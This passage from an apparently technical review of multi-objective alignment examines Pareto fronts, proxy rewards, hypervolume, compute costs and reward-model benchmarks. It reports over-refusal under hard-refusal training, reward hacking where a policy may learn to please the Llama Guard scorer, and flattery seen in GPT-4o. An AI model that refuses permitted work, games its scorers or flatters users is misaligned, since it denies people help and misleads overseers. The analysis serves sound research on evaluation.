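Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts, with five weightings of quality against conciseness. RACO produced the outermost front on both models. They also prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the weighted loss has zero gradient wherever RACO converges. Plain weighted training stops at the same kind of point, so in theory RACO reaches no region that weighted sums cannot. Its advantage must come from finding better stopping points or getting further in the same number of steps, so the front from plain weighted training was at least partly the result of poor optimisation.

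The same experiment also contains a conflict that no training method could remove. In 60% of the 92,858 comparisons, the summary that people preferred was the longer one, so the quality label and the conciseness label point in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues score a policy on each objective by its average margin,

$$m=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x))\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the winner on that objective and $y^-$ the loser. On a pair with opposed labels, the two margins always add up to 1, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. If $b$ is the average margin on the other 40% of pairs, and the test pairs have the same mix, then

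$$m_{\text{quality}}+m_{\text{conciseness}}=0.6+0.8\,b\le 1.4.$$

Both margins can rise together only if the policy improves on the pairs whose labels agree. But even this conflict is about ranking existing summaries, and a policy that writes its own summaries may still produce one that is both shorter and better.

### When refusal counts as the only safe answer

Huang and colleagues' helpfulness judge was told to ignore danger, so a refusal to explain how to make a bomb had to score near the bottom of its scale, and clear instructions near the top. The scoring rule therefore guarantees a trade-off between helpfulness and safety on such requests. Whether it also guarantees one on less extreme requests depends on what counts as a safe answer.

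*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes part of GPT-5's training, changed that definition. Under refusal training, a model judges whether the user's request is acceptable and then either complies or declines. Safe-completion training instead assesses the safety of the answer, and encourages as much help as the safety policy allows. The difference matters most for dual-use requests, where the same knowledge can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. A model might explain the general principle but leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI reported that this made the model more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

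If that result holds outside OpenAI's own tests, refusal training had not reached the real Pareto front. The size of the gap depends on how often a safe and useful partial answer exists. Suppose that 70 out of 100 risky requests have a safe partial answer worth 0.6 on helpfulness, and the other 30 can only be safely refused, which is worth 0. A policy that always refuses averages 0, and one that always complies averages 1. Giving the partial answers and refusing the rest raises the average from 0 to 0.42 without any loss of safety. In this invented case, 42% of the apparent loss of helpfulness came from treating refusal as the only safe response, and the other 58% reflects a real conflict between the objectives.

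None of the studies discussed here reports such a split for a real set of requests. Estimating one would require people to write the best safe answer they can to each request and then rate it on both objectives. The split would probably vary widely by topic. Questions about medicines or network security often leave room for a partial answer, but a request for a stranger's home address leaves very little.

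MORA trains a related skill using merged prompts. One prompt asked how to balance the equation for burning methane and how to make a bomb. The original Llama model began to answer both questions. After training with MORA, it worked through the equation and declined to explain how to make a bomb. The chemistry part makes the answer helpful, but the objectives still conflict on the bomb request.

### Proxies that create or hide a conflict

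Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards in their study of cross-objective interference. They used simple rules for almost all of their rewards to avoid the scoring errors of learned judges. This is a sensible precaution, but some of the rules determine in advance which conflicts an experiment can show.

On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the helpfulness reward is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. Lu and Jiang chose this measure because earlier research had found that longer responses accounted for most of the reward gains from training for helpfulness. The conciseness reward, as in the mathematics experiments, favours responses shorter than the run's average so far. Below 150 words, the helpfulness reward therefore favours adding words and the conciseness reward favours removing them, whether or not the words are useful.

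Even so, helpfulness and conciseness scores can both be high. MGDA, a method that looks for a step that improves every objective, scored 1.000 on helpfulness and 0.959 on conciseness, compared with 0.715 and 0.904 for equal weights. This is possible because a higher word count stops raising the score at 150 words, while the length limit depends on what the policy wrote earlier. A policy that starts with long answers and settles slightly above 150 words can get nearly full marks on both. In exchange, MGDA followed fewer of the user's instructions (0.541 against 0.693).

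The moving limit also makes the conciseness scores hard to compare, since each run has its own limit. When Lu and Jiang trained a model to write programs, the programs shrank to about a quarter of their original length, yet conciseness fell from 1.000 to 0.864. The score had started at 1.000 because there was no earlier average to beat. A front that plots conciseness across several runs therefore mixes several scales, which counting tokens would avoid.

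For news summaries, coverage is the share of a reference summary's words that appear in the same order in the policy's summary, and faithfulness is the share of the policy's words that match the reference in this way. Suppose the reference has 20 words. A four-word fragment of it scores 0.2 on coverage and 1 on faithfulness. A 40-word summary that contains the whole reference scores 1 on coverage and 0.5 on faithfulness, even if the other 20 words accurately report facts from the article. The measured trade-off is then largely between short and long summaries. In the experiment, faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 as the summaries collapsed to about four tokens, so the higher score did not mean better summaries.

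A proxy can also hide a conflict. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, Lu and Jiang scored harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language. The policy scored 0.999 both before and after training. Its helpfulness score, another capped word count, rose from 0.390 to 0.717, so its answers became considerably longer. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the classifier detects toxic language, not unsafe compliance. Polite instructions for a crime could receive a perfect score, so the unchanged harmlessness score is no evidence that helpfulness and safety were compatible.

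The flat harmlessness score also led COVER, their controller, to weight the objectives badly. Because the score could hardly vary, its covariance stayed below the target, and COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to 71%, without any benefit.

### Judging with the scorer used in training

Using a more capable proxy for both training and evaluation creates a different problem, because reward hacking then counts as progress. The whole Pareto front can move outwards while readers see no improvement, or it can look flat because the policy has learned to get high scores from both scorers without satisfying readers.

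Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard both to separate safe from unsafe answers in MORA's training data and to score harmlessness on AdvBench. In their preliminary experiments, DPO on the dataset's existing safety labels reached 90.4% harmlessness. Building training pairs from the policy's own responses, filtered by Llama Guard and without merging prompts, raised this to between 97.5% and 99.8%. Some of that gain may be a real improvement in safety, since training on a policy's own responses often helps, but some may come from the policy learning to produce answers that Llama Guard labels safe. Scoring the answers with a different safety classifier or human raters could distinguish the two effects.

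The measure of helpfulness has a similar weakness, even with a separate judge. In Huang and colleagues' example about turkey at Thanksgiving, the original answer is two sentences long and the MORA answer is a history of several paragraphs. Language-model judges often favour long answers, and the reported win rates do not correct for this, so they may overstate the gain in usefulness.

In their safety experiment, Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen and Gemma models on preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, then scored the responses with the two judge models that come with the BeaverTails benchmark. RACO gave the best fronts on those scores. They also had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those from plain weighted training and AMoPO, and instructed it to put harmlessness first. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that RACO won.

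| Policy | Weight on helpfulness | Against weighted training | Against AMoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 63.9 | 78.9 |
| | 0.5 | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| | 0.8 | 53.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.2 | 57.8 | 43.4 |
| | 0.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| | 0.8 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| | 0.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| | 0.8 | 54.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, base | 0.2 | 57.8 | 66.3 |
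| | 0.5 | 59.0 | 71.1 |
| | 0.8 | 70.5 | 76.5 |

RACO won more often than not in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The six exceptions were all on the Qwen base model and the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the two on which Chen and colleagues considered RACO the only method with consistently balanced results. They explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness, and that the judge, GPT-5.1, gave more weight to harmlessness. This explanation is plausible, but it shows that an overall win rate is another scalarisation. Having GPT-5.1 judge each objective separately would have been a better check on the fronts.

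### How noise produces a front

The percentages in that table are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, counting a tie as half a win. With so few prompts, a method exactly as good as its rival would usually score between about 39% and 61%. Most of the 24 results, including all six of RACO's losses, fall within that range.

Noise matters more once a team selects its best result. Suppose ten policies are equally good and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about $1.54s$ above the true score. If every policy passes 80% of the time on a test with 500 prompts, $s$ is 1.8 percentage points, so the selected policy looks about 2.8 points better than it is, on average. The bias shrinks if the policies differ by much more than the noise.

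With two objectives, noise can produce an apparent trade-off out of nothing. Take ten identical policies again, with independent errors on both scores. The expected number of policies that no other appears to dominate is

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10}\approx 2.9.$$

A plot would therefore show about three policies on the front. Among these, any policy that looks more helpful than another must also look less harmless, or it would dominate the other. About five of the ten identical policies would be on the front with three objectives, and about eight with five. A front that contains most of the candidates may reflect the number of objectives more than any conflict between them.

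Choosing a method's settings has the same effect as choosing among policies. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $c$ for each model family, then used 0.4 for some models and 0.7 or 0.8 for others. Plain weighted training has no such setting. If they used the same prompts to choose $c$ and to compare the methods, part of RACO's lead would be luck.

To correct for this, the team can choose the policies on one set of prompts and score them again on another, so that the new scores don't carry the same lucky errors. To find out whether the training method reliably produces such policies, the team also has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because retesting one policy doesn't show how another run would turn out.

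### Hypervolume can reverse a ranking

Hypervolume condenses a front into one number, and computing it requires some further choices. Suppose method X produces two specialised policies, scoring (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), while method Y produces one balanced policy, scoring (0.6, 0.65).

| How hypervolume is calculated | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point (0, 0) | 0.450 | 0.390 |
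| Reference point (0.2, 0.2) | 0.130 | 0.180 |
| Reference point (0, 0), after squaring every score | 0.138 | 0.152 |

X wins with the first reference point and Y with the second, although no policy has changed. A higher reference point gives less credit to a policy that is weak on one objective. Squaring the scores also reverses the result, even though it keeps their order on each objective and so doesn't change which policies dominate which. Multiplying all the scores on one objective by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking if the reference point is scaled too, because every hypervolume is multiplied by the same constant.

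The reference point is especially arbitrary for Bradley–Terry reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Teams sometimes rescale each objective so that the worst policy in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, but adding one very bad policy then changes every hypervolume and can change the ranking.

The usual scale for safety also hides large differences. A policy with a helpfulness of 0.70 and a harmlessness of 0.999 covers an area of 0.699. A policy with a helpfulness of 0.71 and a harmlessness of 0.990 covers 0.703 and ranks higher, although it fails ten times as often on harmlessness. A developer who cares about rare failures should plot the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, or set a limit on it and compare only the policies that meet the limit.

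Noise inflates hypervolume too. If two identical policies have true scores of (0.70, 0.70) but are measured at (0.72, 0.68) and (0.68, 0.72), these small errors raise their combined hypervolume from 0.490 to 0.517, a gain of more than 5%. A search that evaluates more policies has more chances to benefit from such errors, so a fair comparison should give each method the same number of policies and score them on fresh prompts.

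### Objectives that nobody listed

Measuring the objectives better cannot help with a quality that the team leaves out. A search over user approval and toxicity could find an excellent Pareto front and still produce the flattery that OpenAI saw in GPT-4o, because flattery does not lower approval or raise toxicity.

Leaving out an objective can also make a search throw away useful policies. In the five-model example at the start, model C dominated model D on helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose D is much more truthful than C. Then D belongs on the front, but an evolutionary search that discards dominated candidates would already have deleted it. If a team keeps the rejected policies, or at least their responses, it can check them against objectives it thinks of later.

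*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what it would take to learn the objectives from people's choices instead of listing them. Annotators may say that the first option is better, that the second is better, that the two are equivalent, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The fourth answer records a conflict that would be lost if annotators had to pick one option.

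Let $\delta$ list the first option's lead on each of $d$ objectives. In their model, the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | $\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i$ |
| The second is better | $-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i$ |
| Equivalent | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt d\,\mathrm{std}(\delta)+\beta$ |

Here $\mathrm{std}(\delta)$ is the standard deviation of the leads across objectives, $\gamma$ is the annotator's sensitivity to conflict, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are general tendencies to answer "equivalent" or "incomparable". For example, with two objectives, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$, if the first option leads by 3 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness, the annotator says "incomparable" 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model of the total lead would instead give each option a 50% chance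 of being preferred. If the first option leads by 3 on both objectives, the annotator prefers it 88% of the time.

Drago and colleagues prove that the objectives are only partly recoverable, even from unlimited answers of this kind. With two objectives, the data leave only two ambiguities. The first is which objective is helpfulness and which is harmlessness. The second is the size of the conflict. The answers can show that a trade-off exists but not how steep it is, because a sensitive annotator facing a mild conflict gives the same answers as an insensitive one facing a severe conflict.

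With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well, because the model depends only on the total and spread of the leads. Leads of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same total and, up to rounding, the same spread, so they produce the same answers. The learned objectives could therefore show one quality improving, one getting worse and a third unchanged when in fact one improved at the expense of the other two.

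These ambiguities affect the front that the search finds. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues prove that any policy maximising a weighted sum of the learned objectives also maximises some weighted sum of the true ones. But the search may miss the ends of the true front. If the learned conflict is half its true size, varying the weight on a learned objective from 0 to 1 is equivalent to varying the true weight only from 0.25 to 0.75. With three objectives, the guarantee is approximate when the weights are far from equal, and with more than three it holds only when they are close to equal.

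The theory also assumes that the learner is given the number of objectives and the relevant features of the options. Annotators may call two options incomparable because the question is ambiguous, which would look like a conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues illustrate their results with a simulated grid world, so we don't yet know how well the approach would work on language-model responses. For now, it can help locate disagreements but cannot give a developer a complete list of objectives.

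### Tests that separate a conflict from an artefact

The most direct test is to take a sample of prompts where the trade-off appears and have people or a stronger model try to write answers that do better on both objectives. Other people then rate these answers on each objective without knowing their source. If the attempts succeed, there is no response-level conflict on those prompts, and the trade-off comes from the training or the scoring. If careful writers keep failing, as they would with a request for working bomb instructions, a response-level conflict is much more likely.

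When better answers exist but the policy doesn't produce them, the next step is to test the optimisation. One check is whether each policy beats the others on the weighting it was trained with. Some of Kong and colleagues' per-weight policies failed this check, as did Lu and Jiang's IFEval runs. The policy trained with equal weights averaged 0.771 over the three objectives, while one trained with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 averaged 0.854. The conciseness limit differs between the runs, but the second policy also has the higher average on the other two objectives, 0.803 to 0.704. The equal-weight policy was therefore well short of the best compromise, so its losses on individual objectives are a poor measure of the trade-off the objectives require. Changing the order of the data, the update rule or the model size can also reveal that a policy falls short of the best compromise.

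A team can test whether the scoring is responsible for a trade-off by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge. If the trade-off disappears when human raters replace a word count, the word count created it. If a trade-off appears when a classifier for dangerous instructions replaces one for rude language, the old classifier had failed to detect it. The team should score both objectives on the same prompts where possible and report results by type of request. Otherwise, a policy that confuses two kinds of request looks like evidence of a real conflict between the objectives.

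A conflict that remains after new answers, better training, independent judges and fresh prompts should be treated as real, at least for the models and requests tested. It can still disappear later, because failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that none exists. The conflict is clearest when the judgements themselves are opposed, as when two users want different answers to the same question. Someone then has to decide whose preference counts or let each user choose.

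## What does a multi-objective search cost?

In the most direct search, a team trains a separate policy for every set of weights, so the cost depends first on how many sets there are. If the weights move in steps of $1/H$, the team is sharing out $H$ equal parts among $m$ objectives, and the number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{H+m-1}{m-1}.$$

Steps of 0.1 mean $H=10$:

| Objectives | Sets of weights | Sets that give every objective some weight |
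|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 4 | 286 | 84 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |

With five objectives, 875 of the 1,001 runs would give at least one objective zero weight. Skipping them would still leave 126 runs. A grid with steps of 0.25 would need only 70 runs in total, but evenly spaced weights often produce policies that bunch together, so a coarse grid can miss the middle of the front.

### GPU-hours for four methods

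*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared how many GPU-hours four methods took to train, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The comparison used Llama 2 7B on Nvidia A100 processors, with ten preferences over two objectives.

| Method | Assistant task | Summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Per-weight training | 726.5 | 216.9 |
| Rewarded soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.3 | 5.7 |
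| UC-MOA, existing data only | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| UC-MOA, two further rounds | 11.3 | 2.8 |

Per-weight training for the assistant would take nearly four days on the team's eight-GPU server. At about 73 GPU-hours a run, a grid of 66 runs would need 4,800 GPU-hours, and a grid of 1,001 would need 73,000, which is more than a year on the same server.

The number of runs does not explain all the differences in the table. Rewarded soups needs only two specialists here, at about 35 GPU-hours each, so one specialist used half as many GPU-hours as one weighted-sum run. A weighted-sum run scores each response with two reward models instead of one, but these were much smaller than the policy, so the two kinds of run probably differed in other ways too.

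Rewards-in-Context and UC-MOA each train a single policy that can change its balance between objectives on request. Rewards-in-Context puts the desired scores into the prompt as numbers. Cheng and colleagues argue that language models handle such numbers poorly, so UC-MOA uses labels instead. It first learns ten utility functions, which are rules for turning the objective scores into one number. Each response in the training data gets the label of the function under which it ranks highest relative to the other responses. The model then learns to reproduce each response from its prompt and label. In further rounds, the model writes new responses and trains on the good ones.

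This takes little compute because the model learns by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal in a strong sense, but they assume that, for each label, the model already does as well as any policy could under the corresponding function, which imitation does not guarantee. They also do not state whether the table includes learning the utility functions, a step they acknowledge can be computationally intensive.

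The evidence that the labels work is encouraging but thin. UC-MOA's fronts lay outside those of the other methods, and people preferred its responses to those of Rewards-in-Context in 46 of 60 votes, but the votes came from 12 people judging the same five prompts. In another test, the researchers requested the ninth function, and the responses scored 0.68 on it, against 0.49 to 0.58 on the other nine. Some functions may give most responses high scores, so a better test would compare scores on the ninth function when it is requested with scores on it when another function is requested.

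### Timings from other searches

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* gives average training times for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three objectives. On eight Nvidia H200 processors, the hypervolume method took 14 hours (112 GPU-hours) and the gradient method took 24 hours (192 GPU-hours). Each figure covers one training run, and the points on the front are versions of the policy from different stages of that run. The hypervolume method requires the developer to fix the weights beforehand, and it tests the policy on validation problems after every training step.

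The gradient method reached its front in an average of 6.1 fewer steps than training with fixed weights, which took about 70, so it needed about 9% fewer. But a full run took 71% longer than one with the hypervolume method, for the same number of passes through the data, so fewer steps may not mean less time. The gradient method has to calculate a gradient for each objective, though the researchers reduced this work by using only the network's middle layers. These times also exclude the runs needed to choose the settings. For the gradient method, the researchers considered three learning rates, four schedules and three regularisation strengths, which would make 36 combinations if they tried them all.

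Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithm for searching over reward model training data took under 70 seconds to run 3,000 steps on four Nvidia H100 processors. MoCo took more than 500 seconds, MOML more than 2,000 and FORUM more than 20,000. These three slower methods repeat an inner loop of 50 steps, which Zhang and colleagues' algorithm avoids.

These times are for a small network and one set of preferences. Ten sets with five repeats each would take just under an hour. The amount of computation may also rise steeply with more objectives. The researchers' upper bound on the number of validation gradients grows with the cube of the number of objectives, so going from five to ten could multiply that work by eight. On a language model with 1 billion parameters, FORUM ran out of memory unless the researchers cut its inner loop from 40 steps to two, and then its validation loss did not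 fall.

*ParetoHqD* describes a method that keeps each run short by training on a small set of selected responses. The method fine-tunes a separate model for each preference in two stages, first on existing responses and then on new ones written by a few of the first-stage models. Eleven preferences would therefore take 22 short runs and 66 would take 132, with one model to store per preference. Before the first run, every reward model has to score every response in the dataset.

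### PAMA's saving in calculations

Other methods avoid the grid by looking for one balanced policy. MGDA, one of the methods in Lu and Jiang's comparison, searches for the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\nabla L_i\Big\|^2,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i c_i=1,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss for objective $i$. If the result is not zero, a small step against it improves every objective. With $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, this takes on the order of $n^2d$ calculations, because the method has to compare every pair of gradients.

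*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes a shortcut called PAMA. It minimises an upper bound that depends on the responses' advantages, which are single numbers, so finding the weights takes on the order of $n$ calculations. For ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, He and Maghsudi say, this replaces about $10^{12}$ calculations with ten.

That comparison covers only the step that finds the weights. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so one response of 500 tokens takes $3\times10^{13}$ calculations. This is 30 times what PAMA saves, and each update uses many responses. More importantly, PAMA does not need a separate gradient for each objective. Storing ten gradients would take 200 GB at two bytes per number. He and Maghsudi trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a single Nvidia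 A6000 processor.

The shortcut may also make learning harder. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, and under He and Maghsudi's formula the combined advantage is then the smallest of the individual advantages. If a developer applied this to each response separately, the policy would learn nothing from a response that scored well on correctness but below average on brevity, because its combined advantage would be zero.

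In He and Maghsudi's own experiments, PAMA did better than weighted sums and an approximate version of MGDA. Each experiment had two objectives, one of which was always longer responses. But in Lu and Jiang's main comparison, PAMA failed to learn on both models shown. In the GRPO experiments on dynamic reward weighting, it reached an accuracy of 0.36, against about 0.83 for fixed weights, and its responses averaged 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. That study used its own implementation of PAMA because the original code was not public. Lu and Jiang worked on both studies in which PAMA did poorly, so a faulty implementation remains possible.

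### Why the figures do not make a ranking

The next table converts the timings to GPU-hours.

| Search | GPU-hours | Processor | Model | Objectives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC-MOA, two further rounds | 11.3 | A100 | Llama 2 7B | 2 | One policy with ten settings |
| Hypervolume method | 112 | H200 | Qwen3-8B | 3 | Several versions from one run |
| Gradient method | 192 | H200 | Qwen3-8B | 3 | Several versions from one run |
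| Data weighting | under 0.08 | H100 | Small network | 5 | One reward model |

An H200 does more computation in an hour than an A100. Copying an existing answer takes far less computation than generating eight new answers to every problem, as the hypervolume and gradient methods do. The search that uses the least compute in the table does not train a language model. A fair comparison would run every method on the same model, data and hardware until each reached a given hypervolume on new prompts, and would count the runs used to choose settings.

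The methods that use less compute also lack some advantages of a full grid. Rewarded soups depends on averaged networks performing well. UC-MOA and ParetoHqD train on existing responses and others that the model can already write, so they are less likely to find a better kind of answer. The gradient method and PAMA do not let the developer request a particular balance. If one of these methods finds a poor front, the team needs some full training runs for comparison to tell whether the objectives or the method caused it.

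### Labels, tests and repeats

None of these figures include labelling, because the researchers used ready-made reward models, existing ratings or simple rules. A team with a new objective may have none of these. HelpSteer, for example, contains 185,600 ratings, five for each response. If each rating took 20 seconds, the whole set would take annotators about 1,030 hours. Adding a sixth attribute later would take another 206 hours, plus the time to read the responses again.

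The amount of evaluation grows with the number of candidates. Testing 66 policies on 1,000 prompts produces 66,000 responses, and scoring them on three objectives takes 198,000 judgements. Finding rare failures takes more prompts. If a policy gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, a team needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Averaging the parameters of two specialists takes almost no computation, but every average the team considers using needs the same tests as a newly trained policy.

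Repeating each run with three random seeds triples the training cost. In a study of dynamic reward weighting, results from the REINFORCE algorithm varied so much that the researchers ran each set-up three times and reported only the run that converged fastest. They did this for both their own methods and the fixed-weight runs, so the comparison may be fair. But a developer would have to pay for all three runs, and a single run would usually turn out worse than the reported one.

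Storage is a smaller requirement. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 66 models take about 0.9 TB and 1,001 take 14 TB. A team can save most of this space by freezing the original model and storing only a small set of added parameters for each policy. Rewarded soups needs only one specialist per objective, and UC-MOA needs one model in total.

### More objectives rule out fewer options

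Adding objectives also makes the front less useful for narrowing down the options. Suppose a team compares $n$ options whose scores on $m$ objectives are random and independent, with no ties. Let $U_m(n)$ be the expected number of options that no other option dominates. With one objective, only the top-scoring option is undominated, so $U_1(n)=1$.

For more objectives, sort the options from best to worst on the first objective. Only an option higher in this order can dominate the $k$th option. The $k$th option therefore survives if none of the $k-1$ options above it dominates it on the remaining $m-1$ objectives. Since the scores are independent, the chance of this is $U_{m-1}(k)/k$. Adding up these chances for all $n$ options gives

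$$U_m(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{U_{m-1}(k)}{k},\qquad\text{or}\qquad U_m(n)=U_m(n-1)+\frac{U_{m-1}(n)}{n},$$

with $U_m(0)=0$. For 100 options, the results are:

| Objectives | Expected number of undominated options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |

With two objectives, the team can discard about 95 of the 100 options without deciding which objective matters more, but with five it can discard only 56. These figures assume that the objectives are independent, which real ones seldom are. Fewer options remain when objectives tend to rise together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer, and more remain when they conflict.

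An extremely one-sided policy can also stay on the Pareto front. Lu and Jiang's conciseness-only policy solved no problems, but it was on the front because no other policy in that comparison matched its perfect conciseness score. A team that adds an easy objective to its search may therefore have to keep useless policies on the front or find another reason to reject them.

### Choosing a point on the front

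A team that finds several undominated policies still has to choose one, and the front does not show which is best. The team can set weights or minimum levels before the search, or it can wait to decide until it has seen the options.

Fixing the weights beforehand takes the least compute, because the team needs only one training run. It also stops anyone from adjusting the weights later to justify a policy they already like. This works well if the team knows how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, for example when both affect a cost that it can measure, but usually it does not know. Few people could say in advance whether they meant a weight of 0.45 or 0.40 on helpfulness. In the five-model example from the start, 0.45 selects model B and 0.40 selects model C, which is 0.20 less helpful and 0.15 more harmless.

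Minimum levels are easier to state and check. A team might require a harmlessness score of at least 0.70 and choose B, the most helpful model that meets it. This suits an objective that is a requirement, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for falling below the minimum. But the result can depend heavily on the exact level. Raising it to 0.75 rules out B and selects C, whose helpfulness is 0.20 lower. A level above 0.92 rules out every model. Measurement error can also change the result. If B's true pass rate is exactly 70%, it will fall below the minimum in about half of all tests, so a cautious team would require a measured score a few points higher.

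Choosing after seeing the front lets people compare real options instead of abstract weights. They can see, for example, that moving from C to E gains only 0.07 in harmlessness and loses 0.20 in helpfulness, a much worse trade than moving from A to B. But the team has to run the whole search first, and then retest its choice on fresh prompts.

A system with several settings can leave the choice to each user. UC-MOA lets users either score a few example responses or state weights. If they score examples, it selects the utility function whose values are closest to their scores. This helps people who cannot express their preferences as weights, though none of the ten functions might fit them well. If users state weights, UC-MOA converts these into target scores and picks the function that gives those scores the highest value. A function that gives high values to almost everything could then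 be picked regardless of what the user wants.

A team could also combine these approaches by setting minimum levels for the objectives it considers essential, searching only among policies that meet them, and choosing from the remaining front. In the five-model example, a minimum harmlessness of 0.70 leaves B, C and E on the front. The team could pick one of them or let users choose among all three, so that users could decide how cautious they want the model to be without going below the minimum.

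## Can cheaper checks expose the same one-sidedness?

A team that only wants to know whether its reward model favours one objective may not need a full search, which takes a lot of compute. A single test exposed the one-sidedness of Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness model, which chose the right response for only 6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Other checks examine a single finished reward model, or the preference data before training.

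### Scores by category

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth, "ties", covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores.

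Two of the leading scorers in the 2025 results, the 70-billion-parameter reward model INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 acting as a judge, had the same average of 76.5. Claude scored higher on factuality, 82.7 to 74.1, but chose wrongly on 10.5% of the safety items, against 3.6% for INF-ORM. A team that compared only the averages would miss this difference in safety.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two collections of preference data. Tulu has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 selected from existing datasets. These are the results for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where "focus" tests whether a response stays on the user's question:

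| Category | Trained on Tulu | Trained on Skywork | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Focus | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Instructions | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Ties | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Average | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

The first two models' averages differ by about one point, but their scores differ by 13 points on factuality and 16 on focus. Each column shows the best of several runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

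Category scores cover only what the benchmark's designers included. In every RewardBench 2 safety item, the correct response declines the request, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on them. The designers left out disputed kinds of request and removed instructions that badly damaged answer quality, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. These exclusions give the items clear right answers but remove many of the cases in which objectives conflict.

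The scores also predict results from best-of-16 sampling better than results from reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. But when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they came from a different base model than the policy.

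### Preferences hidden in the feedback data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for one-sidedness in the data itself, without choosing objectives beforehand. They turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few components, then learns 32 features that describe how the responses in a dataset differ, with about four active for any one pair.

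A language model describes each feature in words after reading five pairs in which it is strong. To check the description, another model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if these labels do not match its activations. They then estimate how each remaining feature affects people's choices:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more strongly response A shows feature $j$ than response B does, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. A positive $\beta_j$ means people tend to choose responses with the feature, after allowing for length.

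Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the pairs and found that most of the refusals were appropriate and that users had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe response. In Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who pooled the two datasets would train on contradictory labels.

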